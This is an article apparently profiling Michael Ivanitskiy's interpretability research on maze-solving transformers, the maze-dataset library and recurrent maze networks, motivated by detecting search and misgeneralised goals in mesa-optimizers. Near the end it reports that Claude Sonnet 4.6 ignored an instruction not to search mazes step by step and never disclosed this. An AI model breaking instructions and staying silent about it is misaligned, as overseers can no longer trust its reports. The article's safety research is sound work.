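# Michael Ivanitskiy: career, research on maze-solving neural networks, and software

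## From applied mathematics to leading an AI Safety Camp project, 2022 to mid-2023

Michael Ivanitskiy (mivanit on GitHub) is an applied mathematician who studies the inner workings of language models. His field is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a web publication in the field, compare it to turning a complicated binary file back into readable source code. Ivanitskiy earned his PhD in applied mathematics and statistics at the Colorado School of Mines. His dissertation, "Interpretability of representations, attention, and computation in language models", won the university's Rath Award for the doctoral thesis with the greatest potential for societal impact (Colorado School of Mines, *Large language model safety research wins Rath Award*, 2026).

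Of the eight papers up to 2024 on Michael I. Ivanitskiy's page in a computer science author index, five are about small neural networks that solve mazes. Most of that work grew out of "Understanding Search in Transformers", a project he led at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, an online programme for people trying safety research. He also maintains the software library that generates the mazes. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a co-author of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a May 2026 paper on breaking a language model's weights into simple parts.

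In March 2022 Ivanitskiy introduced himself on his website as a first-year PhD student who had worked on game theory, computational neuroscience and machine learning. He was using ideas from the study of sleep to make reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, more robust and better aligned with human values. His plans thus already included safety, though not interpretability. His advisers were Cecilia Diniz Behn and Samy Wu Fung, both in the Mines department of applied mathematics and statistics. The author index also lists him with a University of Michigan affiliation and a 2020 paper on finding the bladder wall in medical images. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023), which describes the maze software, still lists a Michigan email address for him next to his Mines affiliation.

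### Looking for search in a chess model

Ivanitskiy moved from applied mathematics to AI safety with an internship at Conjecture, an AI safety company, working under Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who posted on the Alignment Forum as janus, and with Nicholas Kees. They studied a fairly large transformer trained on records of human chess games and wanted to "find search" inside it.

A transformer is the network design behind today's language models. It reads a sequence of tokens, the units of its input and output, and predicts the next one. It produces longer output by appending each prediction to the sequence and predicting again. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Training adjusts the network's weights until the predictions are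 good, but nobody chooses the method the network uses to make them. A network that predicts a strong chess move may have compared several lines of play, or it may have recognised a familiar pattern.

The first of these is internal search, a process inside the network that considers several possible courses of action and selects one. The group's working notes, *Searching for Search (old)*, distinguish it from control, where a system follows a single path and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. Climbing a hill with one summit needs only control, since every step upwards is progress. Cracking a cryptographic hash is the opposite extreme, because a failed guess reveals nothing about what to guess next. Mazes lie in between because they have plenty of structure, but it is hard to tell early on whether a corridor leads to the exit.

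Search matters to safety researchers because they worry about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. That goal may differ from the one the model was trained on. The two goals can agree on every training example and differ only when circumstances change, and the model would then use its planning ability to pursue the wrong goal. If researchers could locate the search and the part of the model that holds its target, they might be able to inspect or replace the target. On a page of his website about the project, Ivanitskiy wrote that AI capabilities were growing far faster than anyone's understanding of them, and that he believed mechanistic interpretability was the key to understanding present systems and building safer ones. His stated goal was to find the search process, understand it and "re-target" it.

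It was far from clear that transformers would learn to search. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), a post whose drafts Ivanitskiy commented on, gives reasons for and against. A short program that searches for good chess openings can replace a long memorised book of them, which might lead training to favour search. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it must predict. Its layers also don't share weights, so if a search needs the same routine five times, training has to produce it five times.

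Detecting search was a separate problem. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a network's internal vectors. Kees and janus gave the example of probes that seem to read "king safety" from a chess network. Such a probe might instead be tracking how many pieces are left on the board, and even a correct reading would not show that the network uses the fact. In the working notes, a commenter signing as "michael", presumably Ivanitskiy, discussed the same difficulty. He wrote that before talking about search in a transformer, one has to settle what counts as representing a future state. If the network considers such a state and acts on the result, there should be a causal chain from the activations that represent the state to those that produce the action. A probe alone cannot show that this chain exists.

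The chess project did not get that far. In *Understanding Search in Transformers*, his proposal for the 2023 camp, Ivanitskiy wrote that it had turned out "a bit more ambitious than we expected", for a variety of reasons, and that it was still an open question what finding search would mean. In 2024 Jenner, Kapur and colleagues made progress on the chess question. They reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network of the engine Leela Chess Zero represents future optimal moves internally, and that its output depends on them in certain positions. But they studied a different and very strong chess network, so their result is only weak evidence of what Conjecture's model was doing.

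### The proposal

AI Safety Camp's eighth virtual edition ran from 4 March to 18 June 2023. In *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*, the organisers described a programme in which participants join teams to work on pre-selected projects for at least ten hours a week. The research lead, who wrote the project's proposal, guides the project, tracks milestones, changes the plan when things go wrong, and does research alongside the rest of the team. A team coordinator manages meetings and checks on progress. Fourteen teams formed that year, according to the organisers' later review, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*.

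Ivanitskiy, then in the second year of his PhD, offered 15 to 25 hours a week because the project was "basically just my PhD research". He proposed replacing chess with toy tasks that have known solutions. A program can produce as many solved mazes as training needs, and anyone can check an answer. The group also wrote in a follow-up proposal, UnSearch's *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, that evaluations are much easier to write for mazes than for chess.

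He planned five experiments, but called the list tentative and committed only to the first. He would train a transformer on mazes written out as text and measure how often it found the best path. He would then use attention patterns, linear probes and "anything else we think of" to work out how it did so, and whether it had learned Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for shortest paths, or something strange. He admitted that this was vague, and said he knew of no better recipe for interpretability than trying things to see what works. The code for generating the data already existed.

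The second experiment would vary model size and maze size to look for scaling laws, which are regular relations between size and performance. Ivanitskiy wanted to know whether a sudden gain in search ability shows up in the training loss, the measure of prediction error that developers already monitor. If it does, they could notice the gain without testing for it separately.

The third addresses the central worry about mesa-optimizers. Each cell of the maze gets a label drawn from a probability distribution $P$ over $\mathbb{R}^n$, and the correct path leads to the nearest cell whose label falls in a secret target set $T$. After training, the experimenters draw the labels from a different distribution $P'$ and use the model's destinations to identify the set $T'$ that it has in effect learned to target.

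A case with one-number labels shows how $T'$ can differ from $T$. Let the training labels lie between 0 and 1, and let $T$ be the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The model only ever sees targets between 0.8 and 1, so "go to a label between 0.8 and 1.2" and "go to any label above 0.8" fit the training data equally well. Now draw labels between 1 and 2. A model with the second rule will head for a cell labelled 1.5, which lies outside $T$. In general, training constrains $T'$ only where $P$ puts some probability:

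$$T' \cap \operatorname{supp}(P) = T \cap \operatorname{supp}(P)$$

This would cleanly measure a goal that generalises wrongly. It would not by itself show that the network is a mesa-optimizer, because a network that navigates by rules of thumb can also have the wrong target. To show mesa-optimization, the team would still need evidence from inside the network that it performs search.

In the fourth experiment, the prompt would include several solved mazes whose paths lead to a different set, $T_*$. The model might then aim for cells in either set, only for cells in both, or for something else. Ivanitskiy was not sure that a model that sticks to its trained target whatever the prompt contains would always be safer. The fifth experiment would add a set $A$ of cells that paths must avoid. It would test whether the model still avoids these cells after a prompt full of paths that run through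 them, and whether researchers can extract what the network has learned about $A$.

In the best case, which Ivanitskiy did not think particularly likely, the team would be able to build a transformer that searches, setting its weights by hand instead of training it. He called rebuilding a circuit (the part of a network that carries out one function) the standard way to check that you understand it. It is a good test because nobody can set weights from a vague explanation. But a hand-built network that solves mazes proves only that the proposed mechanism is sufficient, and the trained network might use another. Finding out which it uses requires interventions, which means changing an internal quantity on purpose to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. If the team found no model of the search process, he promised at least a blog post on what it had tried and why it failed. If transformers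 turned out to be unable to search at all, he thought that would be "*really good news*", since it would give some extra time.

He was relaxed about the danger that the research would speed up AI development. He accepted that knowing how to build circuits could cut training time, make models cheaper to run or suggest new architectures. But he saw no more risk in his project than in other interpretability work, and he thought a small project had a minimal chance of bringing powerful AI closer when so much more research was going into capabilities. That seems right, although the project's size also limits how much it can be expected to improve safety.

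### A maze of nine cells

The proposal's most interesting claim is about when a model has to have solved its maze, and a small example is enough to test it. Rows and columns are numbered from zero, S is the origin (0,0), T is the target (2,0), and lines are open connections.

```
S---o   o
|   |   |
o   o---o
        |
T---o---o
```

The transformer never receives this picture. It receives text, in a format that Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, divide into four parts:

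| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Connections | (2,1)↔(2,2) ; (1,0)↔(0,0) ; (1,1)↔(1,2) ; (0,2)↔(1,2) ; (0,1)↔(0,0) ; (2,2)↔(1,2) ; (2,0)↔(2,1) ; (0,1)↔(1,1) ; |
| Origin | (0,0) |
| Target | (2,0) |
| Path | (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0) |

Each cell is a single token, and a pair of marker tokens encloses each part. A connection takes four tokens (a cell, a connector, the neighbouring cell, and a semicolon), so the whole example comes to 49 tokens. The software shuffles the connections so that their order carries no information. A wall is represented only by the absence of a connection, as between (1,0) and (2,0). In a test, the model gets everything before the path and has to write the path, and nothing prevents it from stepping through a wall.

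Ivanitskiy argued that a model which learns this task must be "solving the task by the time the first token is produced". Taken literally, that is one token too early, because the first cell of the path only repeats the origin. The model first has to choose at the second cell, between (1,0) and (0,1). A rule of always moving closer to the target fails here, because it leads down to (1,0), which is one cell from the target but a dead end. The true path goes through (0,1), which is three cells from the target, and takes six steps.

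A model could choose (0,1) without having worked out a path through the maze. Suppose it works backwards from the target, collecting the cells that connect to it. It adds (2,1), then (2,2), then (1,2), then both (1,1) and (0,2), and in the fifth round (0,1). It can now choose (0,1) because the other candidate is not in the collection. The collection is not a path, since it has no order and includes (0,2), which the path never visits. Small transformers can learn something much like this. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained them to find routes through graphs and found that they store sets of reachable points, which grow from layer to layer.

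A model could use an even simpler method in this maze. The token (1,0) appears only once in the list of connections, so that cell has a single neighbour and is a dead end. The model could rule it out and take (0,1) without tracing a route to the target.

One correct first move is therefore weak evidence, since a coin toss gets it right half the time. The argument requires a model that chooses correctly across many mazes, including mazes whose wrong branches are too long for such shortcuts. Ivanitskiy did write of a model that "reliably" picks the right branch and so is "in some sense" solving the entire maze. Reliable choices support a somewhat weaker claim, that by the first fork the model has determined which branch contains the target. It need not have stored the whole path, because it computes afresh for each token and can handle the second fork, at (1,2), when it reaches it.

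This bears on a technique he hoped to develop for extracting the future path from the network before the network writes it. The technique might find no path in a model that works fork by fork, even if the model solves every maze. He had partly allowed for this by adding that constraints on the future path would also be useful. In the December 2023 paper, the team tested the first choice separately, and their models did worst on that test.

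### The team and its hypotheses

Ivanitskiy had offered to take up to four people if he did the organising himself, and more if someone helped. He ended up with eight: Alex Spies, Tilman Räuker, Rusheb Shah, Dan Valentine, Can Rager, Lucia Quirke, Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer. The camp and the organisation AI Safety Support both backed the project.

On 7 May 2023, about two months into the project, the team published its plans before its results and invited readers to challenge the plans. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023) describes transformers similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The team generated the training mazes with randomized depth-first search, which carves corridors at random and leaves no loops, so exactly one path joins any two cells. The team distinguished search, which means explicitly considering future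 steps before choosing the next one, from heuristics, the shortcuts a model picks up in training. They expected a continuum between the two and warned that a sophisticated search might be hard to tell from crude shortcuts that happen to be good enough.

Several of their hypotheses concern how a model moves from one cell to the next. They guessed that some attention heads would attend to cells next to the current one on the grid, even if a wall separates them. They expected a circuit that respects walls to require at least two attention layers. At (0,0) in the small maze, for example, such a circuit would first find each occurrence of (0,0) in the list, then attend to the cells on the other side of the connector, (1,0) and (0,1).

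Other hypotheses are about how the model chooses a route. It might discard dead ends. An earlier recurrent network trained on pictures of mazes appeared to do this by dropping, at each step, every cell with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the goal. In the nine-cell maze, one round removes (1,0) and (0,2) and leaves only the path. A model that worked this way would have the whole solution before its first move, so whether Ivanitskiy's stronger claim is true depends on the method a given model has learned. Alternatively, the model might follow several paths in parallel and keep the shortest. The team also expected to find some representation of future states in the residual stream, and planned to look for it by training one probe per cell to detect whether that cell lies on the path ahead.

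Another idea was that the model would give extra weight to bottlenecks, cells that any route must pass through. This was hard to test on the team's mazes because they had no loops. Every cell on the path from origin to target was therefore a bottleneck, so extra attention to bottlenecks would look the same as extra attention to the path.

The authors noted that a model with fewer layers than the path has steps must handle several steps at once, perhaps by treating a corridor between two forks as one unit. They planned to test whether a model was searching or relying on shortcuts by changing the size of the mazes, adding loops, and using open fields without walls. A model that had learned to search should cope better with these changes. For comparison, they had a baseline solver that obeys walls, never turns back, and picks at random at each fork.

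The commenter TurnTrout criticised the link to mesa-optimization, objecting to a sentence about the system "identifying alternative objectives" that seemed "rewarding", and asked what the system was and who desired the outcome. Rager conceded that the phrasing was unclear. He explained that a transformer might learn an objective that achieves the same training loss as the intended one but fails to generalise. For instance, if the target was always in the top right corner during training, the model might have learned to go to the top right corner. But a model could do that without any search, so the connection to mesa-optimizers still depended on finding search. The authors thought it "fairly plausible" that their models would learn no systematic search.

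## What the team found inside maze-solving transformers, 2023 to 2025

The team's first results on how the models work came out in December 2023. Ivanitskiy and colleagues concentrated on two transformers. They trained the smaller one, "hallway", only on mazes without forks, where a model has to pick a direction once and then follow the corridor. It has about 1.2 million parameters in 6 layers. The larger one, "jirpy", has about 9.6 million parameters in 12 layers and learned from mazes with many forks. (The paper's appendix swaps the two parameter counts. Its main text gives them as here, and so do Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, in the poster *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*.)

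The team then tested both models on new mazes with forks and no loops:

| Result | hallway, 6×6 | jirpy, 6×6 | hallway, 7×7 | jirpy, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct path | 24.2% | 82.4% | 36.7% | 29.3% |
| No step through a wall | 37.5% | 84.0% | 41.4% | 29.7% |
| Target reached | 94.5% | 99.2% | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| Correct first choice | 67.2% | 86.7% | 65.6% | 60.2% |

The first choice was the hardest step for both models, as one would expect if it requires looking ahead. A solver that respects walls but picks its first step at random would be right a little more than half the time, because the average cell in a maze without loops has just under two open neighbours. The jirpy model did far better than that on 6×6 mazes but not much better on 7×7 mazes, probably because its training mazes were densely connected only within 6×6 areas.

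But the larger mazes hardly affected how often jirpy reached the target. It did so in 98.4% of them, mostly by walking through walls. In a maze without loops, a model that takes a wrong branch has to turn back, and both models often jumped to the target instead. In May 2023 tilmanr and colleagues had compared the maze models, which are trained only on paths that respect walls, to language models, which are trained on examples of good behaviour but aren't guaranteed to adhere to human values. They wanted to know which changes in the data make a model violate a constraint it had seemed to follow, as jirpy did when the mazes grew by one row and one column.

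### Reading the walls from a single token

To find out whether jirpy stores the maze internally, the team trained linear probes on the marker token PATH_START. It is the last token the model receives before it writes the path, so it can draw on the whole description of the maze. Let $R_l$ be the residual stream at that token after layer $l$, which for jirpy is a list of 256 numbers. For every cell $(x,y)$ and each of the four directions $d$, the team trained a vector $p_l(x,y,d)$ such that

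$$R_l \cdot p_l(x,y,d) > 0.5 \quad\text{if and only if there is a wall on side } d \text{ of } (x,y).$$

A 7×7 grid takes 196 such probes per layer. They worked best at layer 2, where the team could reconstruct the whole maze from one token with few mistakes.

The baseline for probe accuracy on a full 6×6 maze without loops is about 65%, because the outer walls are always there and a set of probes can score that much by predicting only those walls. In the team's wider comparison of models, probe accuracy never got above 80% for the poor solvers. It was above 90% for five good solvers, and layer 2 was again the best layer in four of them. But some models solved mazes well without any map that the probes could find, so good performance does not seem to require a map in this form.

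The team checked the timing with a second method, the Tuned Lens, which estimates the model's final prediction from the residual stream at an intermediate layer. After layer 2, cells connected to the current one became more probable relative to cells that were adjacent but not connected.

The other main finding was a kind of attention head that the team named an adjacency head. The team looked for heads whose output pushes the model towards the correct next token, then examined what those heads attend to. One head in hallway's "layer 5", which is either its last or next-to-last layer, attends mostly to cells one open step away from the current position. Unlike with the heads the team had predicted in May, its attention depends on where the walls are, which makes it more useful for following a path.

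All of this evidence is correlational, because the team did not show that the models depend on the map or on the heads. They tracked the probes during training and found that jirpy's map and its maze-solving improved most at the same time. They called this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" for a causal role. Training might instead have improved both separately. The shorter workshop version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), calls the evidence for adjacency heads "preliminary".

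The two findings also come from different models. The clear map is in jirpy, and the adjacency head is in hallway, where the probes found no clear map. The paper therefore has no example of a head that reads the map. The evidence is also weak for the poster's takeaway that models form no map if they only have to follow corridors, because hallway is much smaller than jirpy and the team trained it differently.

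### From probes to interventions

According to Pochinkov's *AISC 2024 - Project Summaries* (2023), Ivanitskiy also led UnSearch, the follow-up project proposed for AI Safety Camp 2024, with Tilman Räuker and Alex Spies. In their proposal, the three wanted to study internal search and goal representations in transformers, "and whether they exist at all!" Mazes suited the question because the goal can be stated in the prompt or only implied by the training data.

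*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, by Spies, Edwards and colleagues, was the next paper, with Ivanitskiy as third author. The team posted it in December 2024, revised it in March 2025, and presented it at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, and also thanked FAR Labs for hosting three of them, presumably Ivanitskiy, Spies and Räuker, on a residency. FAR Labs is an AI safety co-working hub in Berkeley that hosts visitors free of charge for up to four weeks, according to FAR.AI's *Programs* page. Spies later joined FAR.AI as a research scientist, according to his profile there, *Alex Spies*.

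The paper examines two new models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. They differ mainly in how they represent token order. "Stan" learns a separate vector for each position. "Terry" uses rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares so that the comparison reflects how far apart two tokens are. Stan solved 96.6% of held-out mazes and Terry 94.3%.

Spies and colleagues first looked at how the models build their maps. In the first layer, certain heads at each semicolon attend to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two cells of the connection just listed, and so gather the whole connection at one position. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads do this, as do all four of Terry's. One of Stan's three mostly handles cells whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and the other two mostly handle cells with an odd sum. Every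 connection has one cell of each kind, because moving to a neighbouring cell changes the sum by one. After about the hundredth token, however, Stan's heads switch to attending five and seven places back, to the previous connection.

The second step was to find the map without assuming what it looks like. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector $x$ from the residual stream as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

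where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction and each strength $f_i(x)$ is zero for most inputs. The team trained one on each model's residual stream after the first layer. On average, only about 21 features were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan. When the team replaced the original vectors with these reconstructions, the models behaved as before, so the features had kept what mattered.

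The team then had to work out which features represent which connections. Comparing mazes with and without a given connection often failed, because adding a connection can also change the solution, and other features with it. Instead, the team trained a decision tree for each connection, a classifier that applies a short series of yes-or-no tests. Each tree learned to recognise its connection from the features active at that connection's semicolon, and the features it used became the candidates for representing the connection. In Terry, one feature was almost always enough. Stan used two features, one that was much the same for every connection and one specific to the connection.

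The team then tested whether the heads create these features by replacing a head's output at the semicolon with its average output when the connection was absent. The relevant features changed. The division between even and odd cells appeared again in Stan, but in Terry it was harder to tell which head did what.

Finally, they changed the map without changing the prompt. To add a connection, they set its feature to its highest value in a small sample. They did this at every semicolon, since a connection missing from the prompt has no semicolon there. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. An intervention succeeded if the model then behaved as though the maze had changed. For example, in the nine-cell maze of the previous section, adding a connection between (1,0) and (2,0) should make the model write a path of two steps instead of six.

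This often worked, which is the causal evidence that the 2023 paper lacked. If the model had contained a map but not used it, it would have kept writing the old path.

Adding connections worked better than removing them. For Stan, adding worked in 35% of cases and removing never worked. But the removal result is weak evidence about Stan's map, because the test had to start from a maze with an extra connection, which made the prompt longer than any in training. Stan had not learned usable vectors for the extra positions, so it failed even before the team changed its features. The evidence for a real asymmetry therefore comes from Terry. The team suggests that the models rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it doesn't, which would fit a prompt that lists connections but not walls. Alternatively, later layers may recover the removed connection from its two cell tokens,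 which the intervention doesn't change.

The 35% means that Stan could sometimes use those extra connections when the team inserted them directly into its map. It couldn't handle them as text, so its ability to solve mazes was a bit more general than its ability to read long prompts.

Spies and colleagues think Stan's two-part code also explains why the team had struggled to change a model's behaviour with linear probes. A probe finds a single direction that separates "connection" from "no connection". In a model like Stan, that direction can mix the specific feature with the general one, so pushing along it disturbs both. This explanation is plausible, but the 2023 probes read the map at PATH_START, not at the semicolons. If the team also intervened at PATH_START, the original map at the semicolons would have stayed intact, which alone could have made the attempt fail.

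### The map and the search

A map records which cells connect, and a search uses the map to choose a route. The 2024 paper shows that Stan and Terry use a map, but it does not identify how they choose a route. Changing the map should affect a model whether it tracks reachable cells, discards dead ends or relies on rules of thumb, because all three methods depend on where the connections are. The high accuracy of the new models doesn't show how they choose a route either.

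Saparov and colleagues worked out more of the algorithm, in small transformers that find routes through graphs. They disturbed individual attention links to find those that affected the answer, then traced which parts of the input each one depended on. If point 3 is reachable from point 1 and point 5 from point 3, a layer in these models can combine the two facts and record that point 5 is reachable from point 1. The stretch of graph covered can double with each layer. In models trained on carefully balanced data, this procedure accounted for at least 92% of the examples at every search depth tested, compared with 5% or less in an untrained network.

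Five doublings would be enough for Stan, because they cover 32 steps and no path in a 5×5 maze is longer than 24. But Spies and colleagues did not test whether Stan uses doubling, and Saparov and colleagues give a reason not to assume it. When Saparov and colleagues trained a model on ordinary random graphs, it chose correctly in 93% of cases that required looking four steps ahead but only 26% of those that required five. The model trained on their balanced data, which they had designed to make shortcuts useless, chose correctly in at least 96% of cases at every depth. The maze team made no similar effort to rule out shortcuts.

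*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) comes closer than the maze papers to showing how a transformer uses its internal map. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of Sudoku solutions and found a map organised by rows, columns and boxes, rather than cell by cell as a person might expect. That supports the maze team's move away from probes, which can only find what the researcher thought to look for. They also found a small group of neurons that applies one solving rule, the "naked single", where only one digit is still possible for a cell. These neurons apply a single rule and do not carry out a search, but they do act on the map, and the maze papers have no equivalent.

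Of the proposal's five experiments, only the first led to full published results. The second, on scaling laws, produced only a by-product. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared many models and found that only the width of the residual stream and the length of training seemed to go with better performance, too weakly to draw strong conclusions. The other three experiments, on hidden target sets, changing the target through the prompt and cells to avoid, do not appear to have led to any publication. This is a significant omission because they were the experiments about goals. In June 2024 the team's GitHub page, understanding-search, listed a post on research intuitions, the paper on the maze library and the December 2023 paper. Retargeting was still listed as a next step on the poster and as a planned direction for the 2024 camp.

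The small graph-searching models show that transformers can search. In *Understanding Search in Transformers*, Ivanitskiy had raised the possibility that they could not, which he considered good news because it would allow some extra time. However, Saparov and colleagues found that their models had increasing trouble learning to search as graphs grew, and that neither more parameters nor written intermediate steps solved the problem. They expected future transformers to have the same difficulty under standard training.

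Large models have since got around much of this limitation by writing out the search. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave several models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path, or for a report that there was none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 15 of 100 mazes with reasoning turned off and 96 with medium reasoning. Without reasoning, it solved all eight nearly empty mazes but only 2 of the 15 in which a quarter of the cells were walls. The models typically converted the picture into a text grid and then tried paths step by step. On ten harder 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 got four right, and three of those had no path to find. The test capped output at 8,192 tokens and GPT-5.5 hit the cap twice, so the cap accounts for part of the low score.

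So the weakness of a single pass through the network has given safety researchers little extra time. It does help safety in one way, because people can read a written search when the developer makes it visible. Rodríguez Salgado told Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, not to convert the maze into a grid or search it step by step. It did both anyway, which was apparent only from its written reasoning, and never mentioned that it was breaking the instruction. Detecting this didn't require probes or autoencoders, but explaining how the network chooses each step it writes still does.

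## The maze-dataset library and tests of recurrent networks, 2023 to 2025

To study failures like the jirpy model's on slightly larger mazes, researchers need to change one property of the mazes at a time and know exactly how the software made each set. Existing maze packages made that difficult, so the team wrote its own library, maze-dataset. In their 2023 preprint on the library, Ivanitskiy and colleagues wrote that earlier packages produced only pictures, which do not suit a text-based transformer, and gave too little control over maze generation. Those packages also did not reliably save the settings with the mazes, so someone who opened an old file might not know which algorithm had made them. Ivanitskiy is the first and corresponding author of both papers on the library.

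### How the library makes and stores mazes

The team's usual algorithm, randomized depth-first search, starts at a random cell and keeps moving to a random unvisited neighbour, opening the wall between them. When it reaches a cell with no unvisited neighbours, it backs up to the last cell that has one. The finished maze connects every cell and has no loops. It also tends to have long, twisting corridors, according to the documentation of Yog, another maze-generating package. With forks switched off, the algorithm makes a single corridor, the kind of maze the team used to train its hallway model.

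Wilson's algorithm also makes mazes without loops, but it has no bias towards long corridors. It starts with a maze of one cell, then walks at random from a cell outside it, erasing any loop the walk makes. When the walk reaches the maze, its path is added to the maze, and the process repeats until the maze includes every cell. Every possible loop-free maze is equally likely, so each of the 192 on a 3×3 grid has a 1 in 192 chance. A model trained only on depth-first mazes may rely on their long corridors, and testing it on Wilson's mazes can reveal this without changing the rules of the task.

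Percolation opens each possible connection with a fixed probability $p$, which can create loops but can also cut some cells off from the rest. The library therefore offers a combined method that opens a connection if either depth-first search or percolation opens it. Depth-first search keeps every cell reachable, and each extra connection from percolation adds a loop.

Wilson's algorithm is slow on large grids because its random walks can take many steps to reach the part of the maze already built. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) benchmarked the algorithms in *maze-dataset* and found that Wilson's took about 4 seconds per maze on grids more than 32 cells wide, compared with 0.13 seconds for depth-first search. On grids up to 10 cells wide, depth-first search took 2.8 milliseconds per maze, so generating a million of them would take about 47 minutes on one processor.

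The library stores a maze as two tables of zeros and ones. A 1 in the first table, $A[0]$, means that the cell at that position connects to the cell below it. A 1 in the second, $A[1]$, means that it connects to the cell on its right. For the nine-cell maze from the first section, the tables are:

$$A[0]=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A[1]=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

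The wall between (1,0) and (2,0), for example, is the 0 at the start of the middle row of $A[0]$. The two tables have 18 entries in total, while a full adjacency matrix, which has an entry for every ordered pair of cells, would have 81. For a 50×50 grid, the two tables have 5,000 entries and a full matrix would have 6.25 million. Looking up a connection is still fast, but the code has to check the neighbouring cell for connections that go up or left, because they are stored there.

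Each maze also has a record of how it was made. In *Basics*, a worked example in the maze-dataset documentation, the record includes the algorithm, the grid size and the cell where the algorithm started. The library also saves the name and settings of any filter a user has applied, such as a minimum path length.

The library saves all this in one file using ZANJ, a format that Ivanitskiy wrote. A ZANJ file is a zip archive that holds the settings as readable text and any large arrays as separate files. It can also hold a trained model with its configuration and training logs. According to the *ZANJ* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the format is safe to open, meaning that a ZANJ file can't run arbitrary code, as a file in Python's common pickle format can. ZANJ began as part of muutils, his collection of small Python tools for jobs such as timing code and validating types.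 The *muutils* page on PyPI includes the warning that "nothing in this repo is suitable for production".

### From preprint to reviewed paper

The Journal of Open Source Software published the 2025 paper on 21 October, after a review that began with its submission in April. By then the library had two more algorithms. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the walls in random order and opens each one that separates two unconnected parts of the maze. Recursive division starts with an open field and keeps splitting it with walls, leaving one gap in each. The 2023 preprint also included plans for Prim's algorithm, but the *maze_dataset.generation.generators* page of the version 1.3.2 documentation marks it as broken. If a user selects it, the library gives a warning and uses a variant of depth-first search instead.

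The biggest change was in the text formats. Transformers can be sensitive to exactly how a task is written, so a result might depend on the format rather than on the maze. The 2025 version has 19 settings for turning a maze into tokens, which combine into more than 5.8 million formats. A researcher can keep the mazes the same and change one detail of the format, such as whether a cell is one token or a pair of tokens for its row and column. Ivanitskiy and colleagues described work in progress on how these choices affect the spatial reasoning of pretrained language models.

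The library mainly supports flat rectangular grids. It solves each maze with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. A* does not distinguish between paths of equal length, so in a maze with loops the stored solution may be one of several shortest paths. Some of the text formats don't work on macOS, according to PyPI's *maze-dataset* page.

The 2025 paper lists nine papers by other groups that used the library, two of which appear to be versions of the same work. Nolte and colleagues used it to compare two ways of training transformers to plan, and Dao and Vu used it to improve the spatial reasoning of language models. Cai and colleagues included its mazes in a video benchmark. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) tested language models on mazes with loops from the library. The models tended to get lost when asked for the path directly, but did better when prompted to reason. *The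 Confidence Shortcut* (2026), on diffusion models, follows the library's maze setting but uses its own generator.

Researchers outside Ivanitskiy's circle have so far used the library more for capabilities research than for safety research. Most of the outside uses in the 2025 list aim to improve models' planning or measure it, and none is described as interpretability. Ivanitskiy had expected his project to do little for AI capabilities, and that is probably still right, because mazes are easy to generate without his library.

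### Networks that can run for longer

The library's most interesting use in safety-related work is a study of networks that solve pictures of mazes. These are recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers again and again. If $d$ is the picture of the maze and $u_j$ is the network's internal state after $j$ passes, then

$$u_j = T(u_{j-1}, d),$$

where $T$ is the repeated block. A final part of the network turns the last state into a picture of the path. Since the weights are the same on every pass, the network needs to learn a routine only once, unlike a transformer with separate layers. It can also run for longer on a harder maze. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, compared this to a person who can solve small mazes and handles a larger one by spending more time on it.

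One explanation for why this works is that the network converges to a fixed point, a state $u_\star$ that another pass leaves unchanged:

$$u_\star = T(u_\star, d).$$

If that state contains the solution, extra passes can't make the answer wrong. An implicit network defines its answer as the fixed point, which a separate solver has to find.

Good results on larger mazes suggest that such a network has learned a general algorithm, but earlier studies had made mazes harder only by enlarging them. The maze-dataset library let Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues also change the mazes' structure in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024). Ivanitskiy is the third of seven authors, all but one of whom were at Mines at the time. The paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. Brandon Knutson was also the sole author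 of *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes* (2025), on the same subject.

The study tested two published networks, each with about 780,000 parameters: DT-Net, a recurrent network by Bansal and colleagues, and PI-Net, an implicit network by Anil and colleagues. Both had been trained on 50,000 "9×9" mazes. That size counts pixels, including those for the passages between cells, so each maze was a 5×5 grid of cells. None had loops, and the start was always a dead end.

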